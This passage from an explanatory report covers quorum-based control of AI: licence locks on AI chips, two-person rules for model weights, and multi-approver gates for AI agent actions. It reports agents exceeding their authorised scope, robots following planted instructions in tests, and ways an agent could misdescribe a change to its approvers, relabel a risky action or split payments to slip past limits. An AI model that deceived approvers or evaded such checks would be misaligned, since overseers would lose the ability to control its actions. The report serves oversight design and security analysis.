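Engineers can avoid these problems by making the keys and rules changeable, but then the power over the lock passes to whoever can change them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes such a design, usually called flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out of the chip and can enforce rules. A rule might require a licence for large computations, or the approval of several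 states for a large training run. The rules would be part of the second processor's firmware, and the power to set them could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

Suppose that licences need signatures from four of five states, but the chipmaker alone can sign new firmware. The chipmaker, a government with power over it, or a thief who steals its key can then issue an update that accepts one signature or none. The real threshold is therefore one key. Bybit's attackers similarly replaced the code that counted the signatures.

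The obvious remedy is to require a quorum for updates too. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the same study, allows for a processor that accepts only updates approved by the appropriate stakeholders. But if any four of the five states can approve an update, four of them can use an update to remove the fifth, and if all five must approve, one state can block a security repair.

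Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could stop the chip unless its owner installs an update at regular intervals, for example every three months, to keep the devices secure and the rules current. A state with a veto could then shut down every chip within three months by refusing to sign the next update. The study's third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), considers supermajorities, longer lifetimes for existing firmware when the approvers disagree, and a baseline set of rules as a fallback.

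The fallback baseline may matter more than the voting rule. A state can keep the baseline in force by refusing every update, which lets it block new restrictions if the baseline allows most kinds of work, or force a pause if the baseline allows very little. The states would have to agree on the baseline before the first chip left the factory, when they knew least about what they would later want.

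Old firmware also has to stop working, or an owner could reinstall a version with a known flaw. An earlier design, Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), requires protection against such rollbacks. It would add licensing to existing chips through firmware alone, possibly within a year, and the H100 appears to have the necessary features. But it would be open to physical attack, and the company that signs the firmware would control it.

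### Stopping by accident

Chip licences need signatures to keep AI computing running, so a high threshold makes the computing easier to stop, whereas in most of the cases so far a high threshold made an action harder to take. Any one of Buterin's three bodies could halt the world's AI computing by not signing, and he presumably intends this.

A stoppage could also happen by accident. If each body had an independent 1% chance of missing any given week, at least one of the three signatures would be missing in 3% of weeks, and the chance of at least one stoppage in a year would be 79%. The root zone's operators deal with a similar problem by letting signatures overlap. If each week's signatures stayed valid for three weeks, machines would stop only after three incomplete weeks in a row. The chance of that in any particular three weeks is about one in 38,000. But a deliberate pause could then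 take three weeks to begin.

Each body could also divide its key among five officers and require any three of them to sign. If every officer has a 5% chance of being unavailable, as in the IACR arithmetic, the three bodies would fail to produce a joint signature 0.35% of the time, compared with 14.3% if each body had only one officer. Each body would keep its veto, and a thief would need three officers' shares from each of the three bodies.

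An attacker could cause a shutdown much more easily, because disrupting one body would be enough. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or even an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, might use a remote disabling mechanism to attack computing infrastructure, and that this could endanger people as well as cost money.

### What governments and Nvidia have taken up

US lawmakers are considering a much weaker measure. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher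 curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular way to track chips. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. For example, a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. This method uses a key in the chip, as some of the proposed locks would. However, Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out that the Act would not let anyone switch off a chip found in the wrong country.

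Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who is co-sponsoring the Act, wants to go further. In 2025 he argued that chips without the proper export licence should not start, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. He now plans a bill for next year that would require advanced processors to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting. This is close to Petrie's lock, but the reported outline does not divide the power to issue licences among several parties.

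Foster also says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the location requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and the industry association it belongs to has called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia runs the tool and the US Commerce Department audits the results, so no other country is involved.

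Petrie and colleagues hoped that the American export rules of January 2025 would create demand for secure enclosures, because the rules required extensive security measures at some foreign data centres. According to UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*, a new interim rule rescinds those rules. This removes one expected route to a joint lock. The "licences" in the new rule are legal permits for exporters and data centres, which a chip cannot check.

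China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. A government that distrusts a tracking feature is unlikely to accept an off-switch unless it holds some of the keys and can inspect the hardware.

### Two people for the weights

Once a quorum has released model weights, whoever has the decrypted copy can use it indefinitely without the quorum, as a thief can with a rebuilt signing key. A lock on weights is weaker in this respect than a chip licence, which expires.

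*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five levels of security for AI developers. A RAND table of controls recommends encrypting weights, restricting them to authorized personnel and limiting access by role and privilege. Under all three controls, one employee with the right role can still access the weights alone. A two-person rule would require a colleague's approval, so a single bribed employee or stolen password would not be enough.

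The system that stores the weights has to enforce the two-person rule itself. If an administrator can read the file directly, or approve their own request from a second account, one person can bypass the rule. The rule cannot cover everyday use, because the servers that answer customers must constantly load the weights without anyone's approval. In practice it could cover only unusual actions, such as copying the weights to a new place or changing which programs may read them. An intruder would probably look for the route the servers use, as Binance's attackers did with its signing service.

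There is little independent evidence about how well developers do this. A later RAND report, on protecting the research insights behind the models, mentions measures at the lower security levels that most leading developers "might already be implementing", but this is a guess that isn't based on inspecting the companies. A developer's announcement that it uses a two-person rule would not show how well the rule works either. An outside auditor could test the rule by asking an engineer with the highest level of access to try, alone, to copy a dummy file the same size as the model weights.

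Even a strictly enforced rule protects the company against its staff but does not restrain the company itself, because the two approvers usually work for it and it can instruct both of them or change the rule. To give an outsider a say, the company would have to hand over a share of the decryption key and keep the weights encrypted outside approved machines. Petrie and colleagues' enclosure could keep them encrypted by releasing them only in a form that specified other devices can decrypt. But the list of those devices would be in the enclosure's firmware, so whoever controlled the updates could add to it.

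### The nuclear precedent

Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, in support of their proposal. They say these locks require several authorized people to unlock a weapon, and argue that this requirement reduces the risk of error or malice and makes the people involved more accountable.

The precedent supports two-person access to weights better than it supports an international lock on chips. The people who unlock a nuclear weapon serve in the same chain of command, so the rule protects against a disloyal or mistaken individual but gives no other country, or anyone else outside that chain, a say in whether to use the weapon. A nuclear weapon also stays locked nearly all the time, whereas a data centre earns money only while its chips are running. If a lock failed closed for a week, an army would lose some readiness, but a data centre would lose every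 service that depended on it.

Sastry and colleagues note that no nuclear terrorism has occurred in the nearly 80 years since nuclear weapons were invented, and they partly credit the systems that govern nuclear technology. Those systems include inspections, export controls and careful accounting for uranium as well as locks, so it is unclear from this record how much the locks contributed.

### Would enough states and chips take part?

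A hardware lock would have advantages over a treaty or a law. A company could not simply ignore it, and inspectors would not have to seize a data centre to enforce it. If the signers published their signatures, everyone would know who had refused. No single state could set the rules, and Petrie and colleagues argue that smaller states could trust powerful states' promises more, because a powerful state could not easily abandon the agreement.

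Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to make its own chips could still leave slowly by resuming production without the lock. In their simple model of whether states would stay in, an agreement could last if a defecting state has at most a 75% chance of winning the race, participants believe that racing carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and they value winning no more than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power.

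A short calculation gives nearly the same boundary. If the existing balance is worth 1, winning 1.5, and defeat and catastrophe 0, then defecting is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.01, about the same as staying. A government that valued winning at 2 would get 1.35 from defecting and would leave. The agreement therefore depends on how much the leading states want to win, and the states with the best chance of winning may want it most.

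Opponents also object to the power such a system would create. Sastry and colleagues write that multiparty control could spread power by stopping anyone from acting alone, or concentrate it among those who hold vetoes. They add that well-meant vetoes have blocked desirable progress before. Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system for controlling computing would have significant potential for abuse. They would reduce it by requiring several major states to approve every rule, or by using the devices only to verify claims, which would give governments no new means of coercion. Buterin's lock would be less useful to an abuser than individual licences, because a state that used it against a rival would also shut down its own machines.

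Existing chips are the most immediate obstacle. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that flexHEGs are not yet available and need significant research, and Petrie expects new hardware to take years to design and longer to displace the old. If every new chip had a lock from some date, the world's AI computing power doubled every year and nobody retired an old chip, locked chips would provide 90% of that power after about 3.3 years and 99% after 6.6. Buterin wants to be able to switch off between 90% and 99% of it. He expects that whatever a supercomputer can do today will probably be possible on a laptop in five years.

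## Quorum approval for actions by AI agents

A chip lock controls whether an AI system can run at all. A quorum can also control individual actions. The agent proposes an action, several people sign their approval, and a program that the agent cannot alter carries it out only if enough signatures are valid. The idea has attracted much recent work because AI agents reached systems outside their authorised scope several times during 2026.

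Schrock's *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (2026) describes one such design in enough detail to program. It is an internet draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft is one company's informational proposal, not a standard, and it expires in March 2027.

### What EP-QUORUM checks

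The organisation first writes a policy that lists the eligible approvers and their roles, the number who must approve, and the time allowed between the first approval and any later one (15 minutes by default). Each approver then signs on a device that checks a PIN or fingerprint, and the signed data includes a hash of the exact action. Before acting, the program that performs the action, called the executor, checks that:

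- every signature is valid and covers this action
- every approver is on the policy's list, in the role given there
- nobody has approved twice or approved their own request, and no two approvals come from the same key
- there are enough approvals, within the time allowed and in the right order if the policy sets one

The executor refuses the action if any check fails or if it encounters something it does not recognise. Because the approvers sign separately, the record shows who approved the action, which a plain threshold signature would hide.

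The executor must take the policy from its own trusted source. Otherwise an attacker could submit one approval along with a policy that requires only one. The check for repeated keys detects one device registered under two names, but not one person who has registered two devices under two names, so whoever enrols the approvers has to prevent that.

In its simplest mode, EP-QUORUM counts approvers without requiring any mix of roles, so a 3-of-5 policy should list at most two people from any one organisation.

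A policy can also set the order of signatures, for example by requiring an inspector to sign after the official whose decision she is inspecting. This reduces availability somewhat, because an ordered 3-of-5 policy requires the first three people on the list, and the fourth cannot stand in if the second is absent.

In the July version, each approver's signature covered a hash of the previous approver's request, and Schrock claimed that nobody could reorder or backdate the approvals. But an organiser could write all the requests in advance and have the inspector sign first. Schrock withdrew the claim in the September version, where each signature covers the previous approver's finished signature, which nobody can know before that approver makes it. This still does not prove when anyone signed, or that the inspector read what the official had approved.

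The company tests the design by running valid and invalid sample cases through three programs written in different languages. Schrock describes the programs' agreement as a consistency check, because one team wrote all three, and does not claim a formal proof of the new ordering method. Comparing the programs could not have exposed the July flaw, because all three implemented the same design.

### Approving an action and holding a share

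EP-QUORUM does not split a key. Schrock warns that combining m shares of a secret proves only that enough shares came together, not that m people reviewed anything, and forbids implementers to present combined shares as proof of review by m people. In the Binance theft, for example, machines made valid signatures that no person had approved.

Approvers' signatures do not move money by themselves, and a thief who controls the executor's key can act without them. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (2026), a paper on payment controls, therefore requires an organisation's payment to have both approval from a quorum of authorised officers and signatures from a threshold of machines. The officers may hold no key shares, and the machines have no legal authority to approve a payment. The two thresholds can also differ. For example, two officers might approve a payment that any three of five machines then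 sign.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent handles payouts for an online marketplace. It can send up to $10,000 at a time without review, and it asks to raise that limit to $50,000. The marketplace's finance department, its bank, its auditor, its payment software supplier and an association of its sellers each provide one approver, and any three of the five must agree to the increase.

The executor puts four fields into a record, and the approvers sign a digest of the record. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) uses the same four fields and a task identifier to protect high-risk actions by robots that a language model controls.

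| Field | Value in the example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Action | On the live payout system, set the limit to $50,000 | Using the approvals to set a limit of $500,000 |
| State | The limit is $10,000, and staff check every new payee | Using the approvals after someone has switched off the payee check |
| Expiry | 17:00 today | Using the approvals tomorrow |
| Counter | 1,207 | Using the approvals twice |

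The action that key holders approve has to name the system as well as the change. If the action were only "set the limit to $50,000", approvals that the company had collected for a test copy with the same settings and the same count would also work on the live system. Similarly, Chepuri and Srivastava include the robot's identity in the signed task because a permission for a small service robot should not work on an industrial arm.

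*State.* The approvers may accept a higher limit only because staff check every new payee. If someone switches that check off after the third signature, the state no longer matches the record and the executor refuses the action. At Drift, signatures remained valid after circumstances had changed. Recording the state prevents this, provided the record includes the circumstances that matter. It cannot include everything. If it contained the account balance, which changes with every payout, the approvals would be out of date before the third person signed.

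The executor must also read the state for itself when it acts. Chepuri and Srivastava give the example of a robot whose positioning system reports Room 101 when the robot is in Room 103, so a correct check approves an action in the wrong room.

*Expiry.* A short expiry limits what a thief can do with old approvals, but people need time to answer. If each approver takes six hours on average, as in the earlier arithmetic on speed, the chance that two of the other four sign within EP-QUORUM's default 15 minutes after the first signature is about 1%. The approvers would have to agree on a time to sign, or the policy would have to allow a longer gap.

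An expiry time does not stop someone from reusing an approval before it expires. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, submitted one signed record 1,000 times to a program that checked only whether the record was less than five minutes old. The program accepted all 1,000 submissions. When it also stored each record's unique identifier, it accepted only the first.

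In the payout example, the state field would stop an immediate repeat, because the limit would no longer be $10,000. But suppose staff notice a problem at 16:00 and put the limit back to $10,000. The old approvals would match the state again until 17:00, and only the counter would stop the agent from using them to undo the correction. The count also has to survive a restart. If an administrator restores a backup from that morning, the executor may accept number 1,207 again.

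### What the signed fields leave open

Approvers read a description of the change, but they sign a digest. If the agent writes that description, it can misdescribe the change, for example as a return to last year's settings, and the signatures will still be valid for the actual change. The executor should therefore generate the main description from the signed fields ("payout limit: from $10,000 to $50,000") and show the agent's reasons separately, marked as unverified.

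A dishonest server could also show each approver different text. Schrock recommends flagging any differences between the records that the approvers signed and, for high-value ordered approvals, showing each approver what the earlier ones decided. However, approvers who see earlier decisions may follow them instead of judging independently. If three approvers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a problem, all three miss it 12.5% of the time. If the later two follow the first, all three miss it 50% of the time. It would be safer to have approvers record their decisions before seeing anyone else's.

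An approver can also sign a refusal, which nobody can later turn into an approval. But EP-QUORUM's checks count only approvals, so, as in the Bybit arithmetic, the others can make up the quorum without a member who is suspicious of the request. Schrock leaves it to the organisation to decide how much weight a refusal has, so it could add a rule that a signed refusal pauses the action. If one refusal always paused the action, each of the five approvers would have a veto, so a compromise might let any one approver pause a request for a day and require two to block it.

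The agent must also have no way to bypass the executor, and a failure can create one. Chepuri and Srivastava warn that a robot's controller must not fall back on the language model's raw commands when the authorisation program crashes. Collusion among three approvers, or threats against them, would also defeat the quorum, although the record would show whose keys were used.

### What other designs have tested

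Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker who controls fewer than t of n approval keys has only a negligible chance of getting an unauthorised high-risk action past the approval check. Without t shares, the attacker cannot make a new threshold signature, and an old signature does not match a new request because the signed digest covers the action, state, expiry and counter. The theorem assumes a secure threshold scheme and an executor that checks freshness correctly. It does not cover approvers who knowingly sign something harmful.

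The experiments mostly tested whether the gate keeps a robot within a task its operator has signed. In one scenario, a hospital robot on its way to Station 101 sees a notice with instructions to deliver to Station 103. The trip to Station 103 would be physically safe, so a check for collisions and speed would allow it, but the operator never authorised it. In 240 trials with planted instructions of this general kind, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed them in 23 of 120 and the smaller open model Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. The gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. The threshold rule had much less testing, consisting of some checks of the code and one hand-built attempt to get round it, which failed.

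An early run also showed that a gate can work correctly and still allow the wrong action. The robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the signed task omitted that condition, so the gate let it return anyway. Once the task included the condition, the gate rejected the same action. Human approvers can make the same mistake by signing a rule that omits a condition they took for granted.

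Fernandez considers an agent that has halted and needs a person to decide whether it may resume. The person signs the decision together with the system's evidence about the halt. Fernandez calls this accountability, not access control, because a person with a valid key can sign a malicious decision and the record will only show who signed it.

An extension requires k signatures from different people. Fernandez tested it on 7,000 scripted events with three test keys. The program handled all of them correctly, accepting complete sets of signatures and rejecting sets that were too small, contained a forgery or counted one signer twice. This is evidence that the program counts signatures properly, but nobody in the test had to judge whether a halted agent should resume. The definition of the k-signature version also leaves out the check on a record's age, so unless the operator adds it, someone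 could keep a fully signed decision for months before first using it.

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which tracks a person's instruction as it passes between AI agents. Each agent adds an entry to a signed record. Two people can approve jointly if the second signs a new token that refers to the first person's, so they must approve in turn. Dalugoda plans for the next version to let any m of n people approve at the same time. The current protocol records what people authorised and leaves enforcement to the application. One key signs every entry, so an entry does not prove which agent made it. Dalugoda analyses possible attacks but reports no experiments with them.

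*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) reviews 317 works and argues that agents' blockchain transactions need safeguards and human oversight because nobody can reverse them. This is design advice, not a test result. The experiments in this group of papers show that software can enforce a signed rule, but they do not measure how often a human quorum would catch a harmful request.

### How many requests people can review

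Suppose an organisation runs 30,000 agents and each makes one request a day. If three approvers must each spend two minutes on every request, the approvals take 3,000 hours a day, which is full-time work for 375 people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, lists this kind of overload as one way that oversight of AI agents can fail.

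Five approvers who can each spare half an hour a day have 150 minutes in total. If each request needs three approvals of two minutes each, they can handle 25 requests a day, or one in every 1,200. Two minutes is also very little time to judge a change to a payment system. At 20 minutes per approval, the group could handle only two or three requests a day. A human quorum therefore suits rare actions, such as changing who controls an account, rather than the ordinary work of many agents.

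Paying for more approvers would let the group review more requests, but outside bodies are likely to find it hardest to supply them. An auditor or a public agency may be able to spare one qualified person for an hour a week. If the rule requires that person's signature, the system can approve only as many requests each week as that person can review in an hour.

### Approval fatigue

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, use "approval fatigue" to mean that people approve by reflex when they get too many prompts. They treat it as a known problem and give no measurements. Schrock gives none either, but warns that adding approvers can worsen the problem, because responsibility spreads until no one feels that their own decision counts. Schrock therefore restricts quorums to infrequent actions with serious consequences.

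The unchecked approval at Bybit fits this account, but one case cannot show how common such lapses are.

Fatigue can make a larger quorum weaker than one person if an organization uses the quorum's size to justify sending it more requests. Suppose, with invented percentages, that an approver who sees a few requests a week catches 80% of the harmful ones, while one who sees hundreds a day catches 10%. Three tired approvers who must all sign would all miss the same harmful request 73% of the time, even if they worked independently, compared with 20% for a single rested approver.

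Schrock suggests recording when each approver received a request, first opened it and signed it. If someone signs seconds after opening a request, the organisation can discount the approval. The server that collects the approvals also records these times, so its operator could falsify them. Signing the record would reveal later changes, but not entries that were false from the start. An approver who knows about the rule can also get around it by opening the request and waiting before signing.

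Schrock also recommends monitoring how often each person refuses, but this does little to identify careless approvers when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, someone who reviews 500 requests has a 61% chance of seeing no harmful ones. In that case, a careful approver would have the same record of no refusals as someone who approves everything without looking.

An organisation could learn more about how carefully approvers review requests by planting harmful ones that the executor will never carry out. Someone who approves 15 out of 20 planted requests is not reviewing them properly. The planted requests must look like real ones, and someone other than the approvers should write them. The organisation would also have to prevent any approval of a planted request from taking effect, for instance by giving each request a counter value that the executor has already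 used.

### Who decides which actions need a quorum

If only rare actions need a quorum, the system must identify them. An agent that labels its own requests can avoid the quorum by labelling a dangerous action as routine. Chepuri and Srivastava instead use a fixed program to translate each request into a standard form and give it a risk score based on factors such as the type of action, the location, the force involved and the effect on privacy. A low score requires one approval, a middle score two, and a high score t of n. The operator or the organisation signs the cut-off points, so the agent cannot lower its score by rewording the request. The translation remains a weak point because a bug that turns two different commands into the same standard action can let a dangerous command pass as a harmless one without a forged signature.

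Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Their gate blocks forbidden actions, approves listed low-risk ones automatically and sends everything else to a person. This default is cautious because a person reviews any action that nobody foresaw, but it takes a lot of reviewers' time. If the lists miss 1% of 30,000 daily requests, people must review 300, twelve times as many as the five approvers above could handle. Unlisted actions could instead go to a single reviewer, who can refuse them or refer them to the quorum.

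Some of the sorting needs no human judgment. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) separates questions that a program can answer from fixed rules, such as whether a payee is on an approved list or an amount is under a cap, from questions such as whether the payee is suitable, which may need to go to people. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* lists events that should trigger a new decision when they fall outside what an agent may do on its own, including a new payee, a larger amount and an irreversible payment method. A program can detect all of these, so they make better triggers for a quorum than a language model's opinion that a request seems risky.

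An agent can get around a fixed limit by splitting a payment. The marketplace's agent could send $50,000 as five payments of $10,000, and each would pass. A limit on the daily total to any one payee would catch this, but not payments to five accounts that secretly belong to the same person. Huang and Zhou acknowledge that actions that are safe individually can be dangerous together, and suggest nested limits on what an agent can reach and spend in case the approval gate fails.

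Changing the list of actions that need a quorum should itself need a quorum, as with the firmware of a locked chip. The request in the worked example is such a change. If the marketplace makes 200 payouts a day of between $10,000 and $50,000, three signatures on the new limit would exempt all 200 from review every day until someone lowered the limit again.
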